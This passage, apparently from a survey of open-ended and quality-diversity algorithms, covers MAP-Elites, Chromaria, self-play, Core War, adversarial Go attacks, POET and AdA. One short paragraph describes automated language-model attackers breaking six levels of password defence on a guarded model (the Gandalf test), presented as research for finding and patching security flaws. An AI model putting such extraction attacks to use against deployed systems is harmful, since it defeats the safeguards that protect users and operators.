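MAP-Elites can't produce such a rise indefinitely, because its map has a fixed number of cells. Once each cell holds the best design possible there, no further improvement is possible. Mouret and Clune acknowledge that the algorithm by definition cannot be open-ended, and contrast it with beavers, whose dams create environments for other species. Lehman and Stanley concede a similar point about their own niches, which are positions on three scales chosen in advance. In nature, an animal can create niches that didn't exist before it, such as its stomach for one organism and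 its waste for another.

The choice of features also affects what the search can find. According to *Quality Diversity*, a feature helps most when new values of it tend to lead towards better performance. A robot that keeps reaching new places in a maze will eventually reach the exit, but a creature that keeps growing new legs may never walk well. Even so, people often want variety in features that don't help, such as the number of legs.

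Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Dominated Novelty Search*, removed the grid. In their algorithm, a design's score is its average distance from the k most similar designs that perform better than it does:

score(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest designs with higher fitness

A slow hopper scores well if everything faster has a very different body, and badly if a faster hopper has a similar one. Nothing outperforms the best design, so its score is infinite and it always survives. Niches form wherever the designs are, and the user doesn't have to set their boundaries.

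This matters when much of a grid is unreachable. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested four-legged robots whose niche was the place where they finished. In an open field, the new algorithm and MAP-Elites performed about equally well. When obstacles blocked parts of the field, MAP-Elites reserved cells for places no robot could reach, and the new algorithm did significantly better. It also worked with features that a program learned from the robots' paths during the run, when no grid could be drawn beforehand. The new algorithm removes the grid's fixed edges, but the robots still face the same maze throughout, so one design cannot become a new niche for others.

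### Neighbours in physical space

In the algorithms described so far, "local" means similar in design. Two four-legged walkers compete even if they never meet, while a walker and a hopper may hardly compete at all. When competition is local in physical space, an organism competes with whatever lives nearby, similar or not. Avida works this way, and successful organisms spread slowly across its grid.

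An organism can escape this kind of competition by moving away, and differences between places can favour different ways of life. The soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* was more likely to evolve into specialists in particular resources in ordinary potting compost, but generalists dominated when researchers added water and mixed the compost.

In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) studied physical competition between learning agents in a world modelled on online role-playing games. The agents move across a map of tiles, eat, drink and fight, and their only reward is one point for each time step they stay alive. Water is unlimited, but a tile whose food is exhausted has only a 2.5 per cent chance of recovering at each step, so agents have to compete for food.

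The team trained agents in worlds that held at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents at a time, then put agents from two of these settings into the same world. Agents from the more crowded setting always survived longer. But the more crowded settings also had more populations (groups of agents that share one neural network), so these tournaments can't show whether the number of agents or the number of populations made the difference.

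On a single fixed map, the team varied the number of agents and the number of populations separately. With more agents, each population explored more of the map. With eight populations instead of one, they settled in different regions, apparently to avoid one another. The increase in exploration was much less clear on maps that varied, where agents explored widely even with few competitors.

Suarez and colleagues conclude that competition is "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". Crowding can push agents to use more of their world, but it can't make a simple world rich. They measured survival and use of the map, but a population can move to an empty corner without becoming more complex.

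Researchers have used Avida to look more closely at whether physical variety helps complex traits evolve. In *Spatial resource heterogeneity creates local hotspots of evolutionary potential*, Dolson and Ofria built eight worlds with resources spread unevenly across the grid, and found that some places were much more favourable to the evolution of new traits than others. In related Avida experiments, uneven resources went with more diverse populations, and more diversity made a complex trait more likely to evolve, but diversity had a much smaller effect than other features of the environment. Diversity therefore seems to help, but it is probably not the main factor in whether complex traits appear.

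### A minimum standard instead of competition

Local competition still ranks creatures, though only against their neighbours. A minimal criterion removes ranking altogether. Any individual that passes a fixed test may reproduce, and passing by a wide margin gives no further advantage. In a dissertation that develops both approaches, Lehman (2012) describes evolution under the minimal criterion as a search for many ways to meet the minimum requirements of life, and under local competition as a drive towards diversity in which competition plays a "subservient role".

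Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution through the Artificial Life World of Chromaria*, made the minimal criterion part of a theory of open-endedness. They proposed that an open-ended system must meet four conditions:

1. Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce. The first individual must meet it too, or evolution can't begin.
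2. New individuals must create new ways to meet the criterion, as trees did for giraffes.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world.
4. The size and complexity of individuals must have no limit in principle.

Soros and Stanley deliberately leave competition off the list. Nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to others, so any ranking may eliminate an ancestor of something important. On Earth, the criterion is that an organism must survive long enough to copy itself. Soros and Stanley regard fitness in nature as a by-product of that requirement.

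They built a world called Chromaria to test the conditions. Its creatures are coloured shapes that move around a flat surface, each guided by a neural network with input from 100 colour sensors and a compass. Each creature has one chance to plant itself, and it succeeds if its mix of colours closely matches the colours in its field of view. At first, creatures can plant themselves only at the world's colourful border. But planted creatures stay in place, and their bodies provide new colours for later creatures to match.

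Every creature that plants successfully joins a queue of parents and gets a turn to reproduce. The queue holds 100 parents. When it is full, the oldest leaves to make room for a newcomer, regardless of how well either performs.

The first experiment removed the second condition by making creatures unable to see one another, so planted bodies could not become new places to plant. Soros and Stanley ran five normal and five altered worlds from each of two starting creatures, for 50,000 reproductions. The planted population spread and diversified in every normal run and in none of the altered ones. They measured the variety of the creatures' paths by the variance in their positions, which was about 1,273 in the normal world and 380 in the altered world in one pair, and 1,579 and 625 in the other.

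This shows how much Chromaria depends on creatures making opportunities for each other, but the result was almost guaranteed, because the altered worlds could offer no new places to plant and so had little room to change. The measure also records how widely paths vary, and a creature can take a different path without a more complex brain.

### How strict should the minimum be?

In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) varied how closely a creature had to match its surroundings. They ran 50 worlds for 350,000 reproductions each and sorted the creatures' colour mixes into 216 bins.

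| Match required | Runs | Average number of colour bins visited | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Very little change |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady, coherent change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | Widest range of behaviour |
| None | 10 | 216 | Chaos, then stagnation |

The strict criterion kept creatures close to the colours of their first ancestor. With no criterion, colours at first varied wildly, but nothing rewarded the ability to plant, so mutations gradually destroyed it. Eventually no creature tried to plant, and the visible world stopped changing. Many creatures ran into walls. With any of the three criteria, the proportion of successful planters roughly doubled over the run.

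The contrast between no criterion and a lenient one is good evidence that some minimum is needed to preserve a useful ability in this world, but weaker evidence that complexity grows. Under the moderate criterion, the world filled with so many colours that they became harder to use as signals, and some creatures stopped responding to them. These creatures moved in a smooth arc and planted when they faced a particular direction, which looks like a simpler strategy than searching for a matching colour.

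Soros and colleagues argue that a minimal criterion is more creative than competition because it lets innovations survive even if they bring no immediate benefit. Chromaria is consistent with this argument, since it produced variety without ranking individuals. But neither experiment included a version with competition, so they can't show that adding competition would have done harm. *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, 2018) presents the Chromaria work as the first systematic test of such a theory in an artificial world. Later algorithms, including minimal criterion coevolution and POET, apply minimal criteria to environments as well as to the agents in them.

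The Avida hosts described earlier also suggest that a minimum standard isn't enough by itself. All of them had to meet one, but they stayed fairly simple unless parasites were present. One can read this as an argument for competition, or as support for Soros and Stanley's second condition, because the parasites and hosts kept changing what it took to reproduce.

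## What do contests between learning agents produce?

The parasites in Avida kept up the pressure on their hosts because they evolved too. Self-play puts similar pressure on a learning agent because it trains against copies or past versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Self-play helped programs reach expert level in backgammon, Go and StarCraft II.

A well-matched opponent matters because an agent learns from changes in its results. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain this with the Elo model from chess, which gives each player v a rating f(v):

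P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

Suppose the constant α is 1. Raising an agent's rating by 0.1 increases its chance of beating an equal opponent by about 2.5 percentage points. Against an opponent rated 6 points lower, the same improvement adds only about 0.02 percentage points, because the agent already wins 99.75 per cent of its games. An agent therefore soon has almost nothing left to learn from a fixed opponent, but it continues to get close games through self-play.

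### Six stages of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known OpenAI experiment in which simulated agents were trained to play hide-and-seek in teams of one to three. The play area contained walls, two ramps and between three and nine boxes. Agents could move the ramps and boxes and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The hiders earned 1 point for each time step when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 point otherwise, and the seekers' reward was the opposite. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. All agents used the same neural network, and none earned anything for touching an object.

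| New behaviour | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | After about 25 million games |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the shelters | After another 75 million |
| Hiders first lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | After another 10 million |
| Seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter | After 380 million in total |
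| Hiders lock all the spare boxes before they build | Later still |

The team had expected the sequence to end when the hiders learned to lock the ramps. Riding a box worked only because a quirk in the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on a box and gripping it.

The sequence also depended on the training set-up. In tests of scale, the standard version took 132 million games and 34 hours to reach the stage where hiders lock the ramps. Runs with batches a quarter of the standard size or smaller never converged. Fewer stages appeared when the team varied the play area less from game to game.

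Baker and colleagues describe the strategies available in this world as "inherently bounded" and doubt that the agents would get past the sixth stage. Once the hiders have locked every ramp and box, the seekers have no tools left. Even so, the hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. The sequence seems to have ended because no further counter-move was possible in this small world, not simply because the hiders had won.

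The agents' skills were also narrower than they appear in the videos. The team retrained them on five new tasks in the same world and compared them with both agents that started from scratch and agents that had trained by seeking out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks. But they were slower than agents that started from scratch at learning to build a shelter around a cylinder, even though they had been building shelters for millions of games.

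### When every winner is worse than the last

Self-play doesn't guarantee that improvements accumulate. If an agent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, the next agent learns to beat it by playing paper, the one after that plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Each agent beats the one before it, but after a million rounds the agents are no better than at the start. Self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its latest opponent also beats all the earlier ones, which is false in this game.

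Most games mix skill with cycles of this kind. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any two-player game in which both sides have the same options, and one side's gain is the other's loss, splits into two parts:

result of v against w = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

The results of contests between agents can be split into two parts. The first is the difference in the agents' skill. The second is cyclic, which means that each agent's gains against some opponents cancel its losses against others.

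Suppose, for example, that each agent has a skill level and a style, which is rock, paper or scissors. The better style adds 2 points to the result and the worse one subtracts 2. Suppose also that changing style is easier than gaining skill, so each new agent is the least skilled one that can beat its predecessor.

| Agent | Style | Skill | Result against the previous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 6 | – |
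| 2 | Paper | 5 | Wins by 1 |
| 3 | Scissors | 4 | Wins by 1 |
| 4 | Rock | 3 | Wins by 1 |

Skill has halved, and agent 4 would lose to agent 1 by 3 points. But every new agent wins, so someone who watched only the latest contest would see steady progress.

If each new agent must beat all its predecessors, agent 3 has to beat both rock with skill 6 and paper with skill 5. Scissors would need a skill of 9 and rock would need 8, but paper needs only 6. Agent 4 must beat that agent as well, and the lowest skill that works is 7, again with paper. Changing style no longer makes up for lost skill, so skill has to rise. This requirement doesn't help in pure rock-paper-scissors, because no choice beats all three and there is no skill to gain.

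### Populations and the spinning top

Balduzzi and colleagues trained a whole population of agents, because a game with cycles may have no single best agent. They first find a Nash equilibrium of the population, which is a mixture of its agents that no member beats on average. Then they train each agent in the mixture only against those it already beats or ties with. This gives each agent a kind of niche where it builds on its strengths. Training agents against opponents that beat them would make them more alike. Rock, for instance, would learn to cope with paper by becoming more like scissors.

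They tested the method on Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides 10 coins among three areas, and whoever has more coins in an area wins it. The game has many cycles. For example, (5, 0, 5) beats (4, 4, 2), which beats (6, 3, 1), which beats (5, 0, 5). The populations trained in niches did better than those from three other methods, and self-play came last. That comparison counted only the final agent from self-play. When the team kept all the agents that self-play had produced, self-play slightly outperformed the two methods that trained against a population without niches.

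*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) describes a game as a spinning top. The top's height represents skill, and its width at each height represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles. It is widest at middling skill, where many styles have their own strengths and weaknesses, and narrows towards the best play.

Strategies of intermediate skill can form very long cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, each player uses its early moves to signal an identity number, and the two then win or lose on purpose according to a table fixed in advance. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. Nobody would play like this, but the proof shows that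 a learning program could keep finding strategies that beat its last one for a very long time without getting better overall.

To test the shape, they sampled about 1,000 agents in each of nine games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. They then simulated training by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through strategies, but those above a critical size nearly always converged on the strongest ones. In a purely cyclic game, populations of any size kept cycling.

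This is useful to an engineer who wants a strong player, but less good for open-endedness. If the top narrows as skill rises, a contest that avoids cycles leads towards fewer styles of play and eventually to an end point.

### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied Core War, a 1984 game with much more room for invention. It takes place in a simulated computer with 8,000 memory cells. Two or more programs, called warriors, take turns executing one instruction each, and the last one running wins. A warrior can kill an opponent by writing an invalid instruction where that opponent is about to execute. The computer doesn't separate code from data, so warriors can rewrite themselves and each other. Human players have written warriors that use tactics such as bombing random cells with invalid instructions, copying their own code, and scanning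 for opponents.

Digital Red Queen, named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, works in rounds:

1. Start with one warrior.
2. Ask a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write new warriors and modify existing ones.
3. Select among them with MAP-Elites, using niches based on how many parallel processes a warrior starts and how much memory it touches.
4. Add the round's champion to the list of opponents, and start the next round against all the champions so far.

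A battle between N warriors awards N points in total, with the survivors at each moment sharing the points equally. If one of two warriors kills the other at half-time, the winner scores 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. The scoring rewards staying alive and eliminating rivals early.

The first experiment stopped after a single round. The team evolved one warrior against each of 294 human designs.

| Warriors | Human designs beaten | Beaten or tied |
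|---|---|---|
| One written by the model without evolution, on average | 1.7% | – |
| Best of eight attempts, taken together | 22.1% | – |
| All evolved warriors, taken together | 89.1% | 96.3% (283 of 294) |
| One evolved warrior, on average | – | 27.9% |

The gap between the last two rows shows that a typical evolved warrior had learned to deal with one opponent and could not cope with most others. Nearly every human design failed to beat at least one of the evolved warriors, but one of those warriors had trained specifically against that design.

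The second experiment started from 96 different human warriors and ran for many rounds. The team measured the champions' generality as the share of 317 human designs they beat or tied with, without any further training. Average generality rose over the rounds, even when each round used only the previous champion as an opponent, so a changing opponent was enough to push warriors towards more general strategies. One warrior that the team picked out as a strong example beat 254 of the 317 human designs (80.13 per cent) and beat or tied with 84.54 per cent.

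Including more previous champions as opponents mainly reduced cycling, in which one champion beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. The team counted 77 per cent fewer of these three-way cycles when a round used up to ten previous champions instead of one. Variety within each round also helped. When the team replaced the niches with a single contest, the search found worse warriors, especially in later rounds.

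### Does the contest lead to variety?

The 96 runs began with different warriors, but their champions came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each champion's behaviour by its scores against all the human designs, and the variance of these scores between runs fell over the rounds. But the variance of the source code between runs, which they measured with a model that turns text into numerical coordinates, stayed roughly constant. Sakana AI developed the system with MIT, and its plain-language account, *Digital Red Queen*, compares this to the separate evolution of wings in birds and bats.

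Champions also changed less from round to round within each run. The setup partly explains this, because the latest champion is one of two opponents in the second round but only one of 20 in the twentieth. The similarity between separate runs is more surprising, because their champions never competed with each other.

The result counts against the claim that competition produces endless variety. An agent that has to beat a growing list of opponents needs a strategy that works against nearly everything, and there may be few such strategies, as the spinning top also suggests. Under the formal definition, an observer who predicts how warriors perform would find less and less novelty if the runs really are approaching one kind of behaviour. An observer who studies the code would still see many ways to produce that behaviour, but variety between runs doesn't show that any one run keeps producing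 novelty.

The convergence is weak, doesn't appear in every run, and would take an exponential number of rounds to complete if the fitted trend continued. The measure may also exaggerate it, because two warriors that beat every human design would have similar scores and so count as behaving alike, even if one won by bombing and the other by copying itself. Some of the convergence in scores could therefore mean only that the warriors are getting better.

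The design of the contest also favours a single strategy. Each run has one line of champions, and old champions never adapt. A new champion has to do well against all of them at once, so a warrior can't survive by specializing, as a parasite can. Sakana AI suggests letting whole populations evolve together, which might preserve more variety. Even then, complexity couldn't grow forever, because the experiment limits warriors to 100 instructions.

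### Strategies written as code

An earlier system tried to build variety into self-play. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, argue that ordinary self-play rewards only winning, so agents explore little and can get stuck with a strategy that small changes don't improve. Their agents are programs written by a language model. The model can switch directly from one strategy to another, for example from driving in circles to following a wave, whereas a neural network agent would have to change gradually.

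They compared three versions. The simplest keeps one program on each side and asks the model to improve it after every contest. The second adapts novelty search. The third combines the two in a form of quality diversity without a fixed grid. It keeps a program if the model judges it new, and otherwise makes it compete with the most similar program in the archive.

The test was Car Tag, in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader. The programs used methods from several areas of computer science, including tree search and reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The simplest version and the combined version both produced better strategies than strong human designs, though the combined version did best overall. Variety was therefore not essential for good play in this game.

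The second test, Gandalf, set attackers against a language model guarding a password. The attackers broke through six increasingly strong levels of defence, and the system could then patch the weaknesses they had found. Dharna and colleagues present this as a way to find security flaws automatically.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Self-play can produce Go programs that play far better than people but can still be exploited, even though in theory an idealized form of self-play converges on a strategy that nobody can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo, the strongest public Go program. They froze it and trained an adversary solely to beat it. With less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version. It still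 won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by luring the program into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then capturing the whole ring. Human experts learned to use the same tactic without a computer's help. The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats people, and people beat the adversary.

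Wang and colleagues treat this as evidence against the view that games like Go have few cycles at high levels of skill. One cycle doesn't show how common cycles are, and Czarnecki and colleagues had themselves warned that training can find weak strategies that exploit a particular opponent. But the result does show that a program can become very strong while there are still easy ways to beat it.

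More rounds of competition did not solve the problem. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The competition did escalate, since each side could beat its opponents from all the earlier rounds. The final defender still lost 81 per cent of its games to a new attacker trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power. That attacker became less effective when the defender searched more deeply, but the final attacker from the nine rounds, trained with 26 per cent of the defender's computing power, still won 42 per cent of games against a very deep search.

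Both attackers used variations on the ring. People can hardly tell the variations apart and find them about equally easy to defend against, but the program had to learn each one separately. Tseng and colleagues also trained a professional-level Go program with a different type of neural network, and it was also vulnerable to the ring. This left self-play as a likely cause. An agent that plays only against an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may never meet the positions that would expose their shared mistakes.

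## What happens when the environment changes with the agents?

In most of the contests described so far, the environment stayed the same while the opponents changed. KataGo and its attackers only played Go, and the hide-and-seek agents had nothing left to invent once the hiders had locked every ramp and box. A fixed environment contains a limited set of problems. Once the agents can solve all of them, extra complexity gives them no advantage, so selection stops favouring it. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue that programs competing at a fixed task such as Go won't learn to write poetry, however long they compete, and conclude that the environment has to change too.

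### Mazes that evolve with their solvers

In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved two populations together, one of mazes and one of neural networks that steer agents through them. Each population provides the minimal criterion for the other. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one current maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one current network solves it. Further successes bring no advantage.

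Suppose network A solves maze 1. A mutation adds a wall to a copy of the maze, and A can still solve this new maze 2, so maze 2 may reproduce too. A's offspring, B, turns corners slightly differently and can solve maze 2 but not maze 1. B may still reproduce, because a network needs to solve only one maze. Maze 2 may then give rise to a maze 3 that only B can solve. Over time, both populations can become very different from how they started, even though neither is evolving toward a set goal.

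In a single run, Brant and Stanley obtained many different maze layouts and routes through them, and the mazes became more complex. They didn't need the archive or the measure of behaviour that novelty search requires. Later versions let the mazes expand without a fixed limit and applied the same rule to robot bodies and their controllers.

Wang and colleagues see two weaknesses in this method. Once a network has solved a maze, its descendants face no pressure to solve it better. The algorithm also deletes any maze that no network can solve immediately, even if a network could have mastered it with a little practice. In their view, complexity can therefore rise only through drift. The mazes start out simple, so random changes have more room to make them more complex than to make them simpler.

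### How POET works

POET, which Wang and colleagues developed at Uber AI Labs, adds the missing practice. Its agents are two-legged walkers in a two-dimensional world, each with a neural network that controls four motors in its hips and knees. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves an obstacle course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. A few numbers describe each course: the ranges of stump heights, gap widths and step heights, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground.

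A run begins with level ground and one untrained walker. POET then repeats four steps:

1. It mutates environments. A course may have offspring once its own walker scores at least 200 on it. The offspring are copies with some of the numbers changed, such as gaps that are 0.4 units wider.
2. It filters the offspring. A new course qualifies only if its walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, and the most novel courses have priority.
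3. It trains every walker on its own course. The program tries 512 random variations of the walker's network and shifts the network towards those that scored well.
4. It tries transfers. From time to time, POET tests the walkers from all the other courses on each course, both as they are and after one step of training. If the best of them beats the resident walker, a copy takes its place.

In the main experiments, POET kept up to 20 courses active at a time and removed the oldest to make room for new ones. The lower limit in the second step is the main difference from the mazes. A walker with a score of 60 is far from solving its course, but POET keeps the course because the walker may learn to solve it.

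### Could direct training do the same?

Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on them from scratch with the same learning algorithm. They made five attempts per course, with up to 16,000 training steps each. POET's own walker had scored more than 230 points on each course.

| Course created by POET | Best score in five direct attempts |
|---|---|
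| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rugged hills | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 |
| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

The directly trained walkers learned to move forward and then stop in front of the first difficult obstacle. Standing still avoids the 100-point penalty for a fall, and any small step towards jumping makes a fall more likely. The same kind of deception trapped the maze robots in dead ends near the goal.

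The team also ran a tougher comparison, using a curriculum that led straight to the target course. It started on level ground and made the obstacles a little harder each time the walker scored well, until they matched the target. The team allowed it as many training steps as POET had used on the target and its line of ancestors. They graded each course by how many of three thresholds it exceeded, one each for stump height, gap width and roughness. Walkers trained on the direct curriculum often solved courses that exceeded one threshold, but fell well short on those that exceeded two or three.

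The team picked every target from courses that POET had already solved, which favours POET. The comparison shows that POET solved courses that direct training couldn't, but not that it would solve a course somebody else designed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee to reach a chosen target. The budget also leaves out the branches of the run that led elsewhere, which someone who wanted only one course solved would still have to run. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

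### What the transfers contributed

In one run, the walker on level ground learned to shuffle on its knees. POET then created a version of the course with small stumps, and a copy of the kneeling walker kept tripping over them until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred this upright walker back to the level ground, where it scored 349 after further practice. When the team separately trained the kneeling walker for 3,000 iterations without transfers, it never stood up and scored only 309.

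To test whether transfers mattered in general, the team ran POET three more times without them. None of these runs solved a course that passed all three thresholds, whereas the normal runs did. This is better evidence that stepping stones matter than the comparison with direct training, because only the transfers differed and nobody chose the targets.

But many individual transfers were probably flukes. About half of attempts to replace a resident walker succeeded in the original system. The team later required a newcomer to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a step of training. The success rate fell to 22 per cent, yet POET created and solved equally difficult courses with about 80 per cent as much computation.

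### Enhanced POET and its count

The original POET could not go on forever because its courses had only a few types of obstacle, each with a maximum size. Hughes and colleagues consider it open-ended to a person trying to predict its courses, because mutations bring surprises but are small enough that a course's ancestry is a good guide to its features. But they expect POET to level off once its walkers can solve every possible terrain.

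*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of obstacles with a second, evolving neural network that takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. These networks start small and produce flat or sloping ground. As mutations add neurons and connections, the landscapes become more intricate, and in principle a large enough network can produce any landscape.

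The change created a new problem. The original POET judged novelty by comparing stump heights and gap widths, and the new landscapes have no such list of features. The team's solution was to compare courses by how they rank the walkers. Suppose three walkers finish in the order A, B, C on level ground. The program converts their ranks into the numbers 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On slightly bumpy ground they finish in the same order, so the distance between the two courses is 0, however different they look. Walker C keeps one leg raised, which wastes energy on level ground but helps it step over stumps. On a course with high stumps the order becomes C, B, A, and the distance from level ground is

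√((0.5 − (−0.5))² + (0 − 0)² + (−0.5 − 0.5)²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

This measure works for any environment in which agents receive scores. On the original obstacles, it needed about 82 per cent more training than the hand-made measure to produce the same range of courses.

To track progress, the team counted the novel environments that a run had created and solved. A course counts if some walker eventually solves it and if, when it first appeared, it was neither too easy nor too hard, judged against every walker the run had produced by then, including retired ones. This excludes courses that old walkers could already handle and courses that no walker can ever cross.

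The team ran each system five times. The count flattened after about 20,000 iterations for the original POET, but for Enhanced POET it rose almost in a straight line until the runs ended at 60,000 iterations, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Growth slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations, because harder courses took longer to solve and a course can't produce new ones until its walker does well on it.

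Enhanced POET differs from the original in its landscapes, its measure of novelty and its transfer rule, so comparing the two can't show how much each change contributed. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its short list of obstacles. That explanation is plausible, because the new novelty measure and transfer rule made no difference to the variety or difficulty of the courses in tests with the original obstacles.

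The team expects Enhanced POET's count to flatten too, once there is no new terrain that the walker could physically cross. They attribute this to the obstacle course rather than the algorithm, which they call "arguably unbounded". But the walker also contributes to the limit, because it always has the same two legs and a controller with two layers of 40 neurons, while the networks that generate the terrain can keep growing. A walker like this can't learn to build a bridge, for example, however elaborate the terrain becomes.

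### Choosing levels by regret

POET's filter relies on fixed scores of 50 and 300 points, which would be meaningless in another game. Unsupervised environment design is more general. A program selects or generates training environments, often called levels, according to how much the agent could still learn from them. A common guide is regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score.

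Suppose a program can choose among four levels:

| Level | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight corridor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Maze with a locked door and a key | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Long maze with a small prize | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Sealed room with the prize outside | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program that maximizes regret chooses the maze with the key, whereas one that tried to make the agent fail would choose the sealed room, where there is nothing to learn. If practice raises the agent's score in the maze with the key to 9, the regret drops to 1 and the program chooses the long maze next. The levels therefore get harder only as the agent masters the easier ones.

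The best possible score is usually unknown, so a program has to estimate it. One method is to train a second agent and use its score as the estimate. Another method, prioritized level replay, samples levels at random and keeps an archive of those with the highest estimated regret. The regret estimate can come from errors in the agent's predictions, such as its forecasts of future reward.

High regret doesn't always mean that there is something to learn. *ROTATE*, which applies regret to teammates instead of levels, gives an example. Two players each take one of two objects at the same moment, and succeed only if they take different ones. One teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second, and the agent can't tell which it is playing with. If it chooses at random, it succeeds half the time with either teammate, while the best response to each would always succeed.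 Its regret is therefore 0.5 with both, and any change that lowers its regret with one teammate raises its regret with the other by the same amount. A program that selects teammates for high regret could return to these two forever, much as an agent that seeks out prediction errors gets stuck in front of a noisy television.

Regret can also reward sabotage. A teammate might cooperate perfectly with its ideal partner but ruin the game whenever another partner plays differently. The agent's regret is then large, but it learns little about cooperating. ROTATE therefore adds a reward for teammates that do well with their ideal partner, and measures regret from every situation that arises in training, not just the start of the game. In two cooperative games, agents trained this way worked considerably better with unfamiliar teammates than agents trained by earlier methods.

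Even a perfect measure of regret can only be used to choose among levels that the program can produce, so the agent will stop learning once it has learned all it can from those levels.

### AdA and its 25 billion tasks

DeepMind tested this approach on a very large set of levels in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained an agent called AdA in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world that the agent sees in the first person. Each task combines a world, which is a landscape with objects in it, and a game, which has a goal and rules. For instance, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. Some rules may be hidden, so the agent has to experiment.

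The largest pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, which gives 25 billion tasks. AdA gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. It keeps its memory when the task resets between attempts, so it can use what it found out in one attempt to do better in the next.

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to be useful. The team compared random selection with prioritized level replay and a simpler filter that compares AdA's scores on a task with those of an agent that does nothing. Both methods produced far better agents than random selection, and prioritized level replay did best. Neither method rewarded complexity, but the chosen tasks still became more complex during training, for example by having more rules to work out.

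The finished agent, AdA, could adapt to new tasks about as quickly as people. On 30 hand-designed tasks, both improved over repeated attempts, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply. But people could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. One of them required the player to use an object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in XLand. AdA's failure there reflects the tasks it trained on, and more training on the same pool would probably not have helped.

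Two further experiments suggest that the environment can limit how well agents perform. Agents trained on the full 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for larger networks. The team also compared two equally large sets of tasks, one simpler than the other, and found that simple tasks could reduce the gains from a larger network. Bauer and colleagues suggest that worlds with many agents may be especially valuable because they put no fixed limit on how complex the environment can become.

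Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA stays open-ended for about a month of training. They attribute the plateau to the limited variety of tasks and size of its network, and think that with ten times the computing power it would almost certainly no longer count as open-ended. Edward Hughes helped to lead the AdA project, so this judgement is informed, but it is inferred from AdA's results rather than from a test of how well people could predict its next skill.

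AdA is nevertheless the clearest case of a plateau in a very large space of tasks. Its 25 billion tasks are combinations of worlds and games, all built from the same kinds of objects, goals and rules. An agent that has learned how to discover a hidden rule has learned most of what it can from millions of these tasks. The number of different skills the tasks require matters more than the number of tasks.

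### Environments written as code

People designed the format of POET's courses and XLand's rules in advance. A programming language is a much broader format, since it can describe any environment that a computer can simulate. OMNI-EPIC, presented by Maxence Faldor and colleagues in 2024, uses a language model to write environments as code. It builds on OMNI, in which a language model helps select tasks that people would find interesting. Hughes and colleagues cite both as early evidence that language models can assemble a curriculum from interesting tasks.

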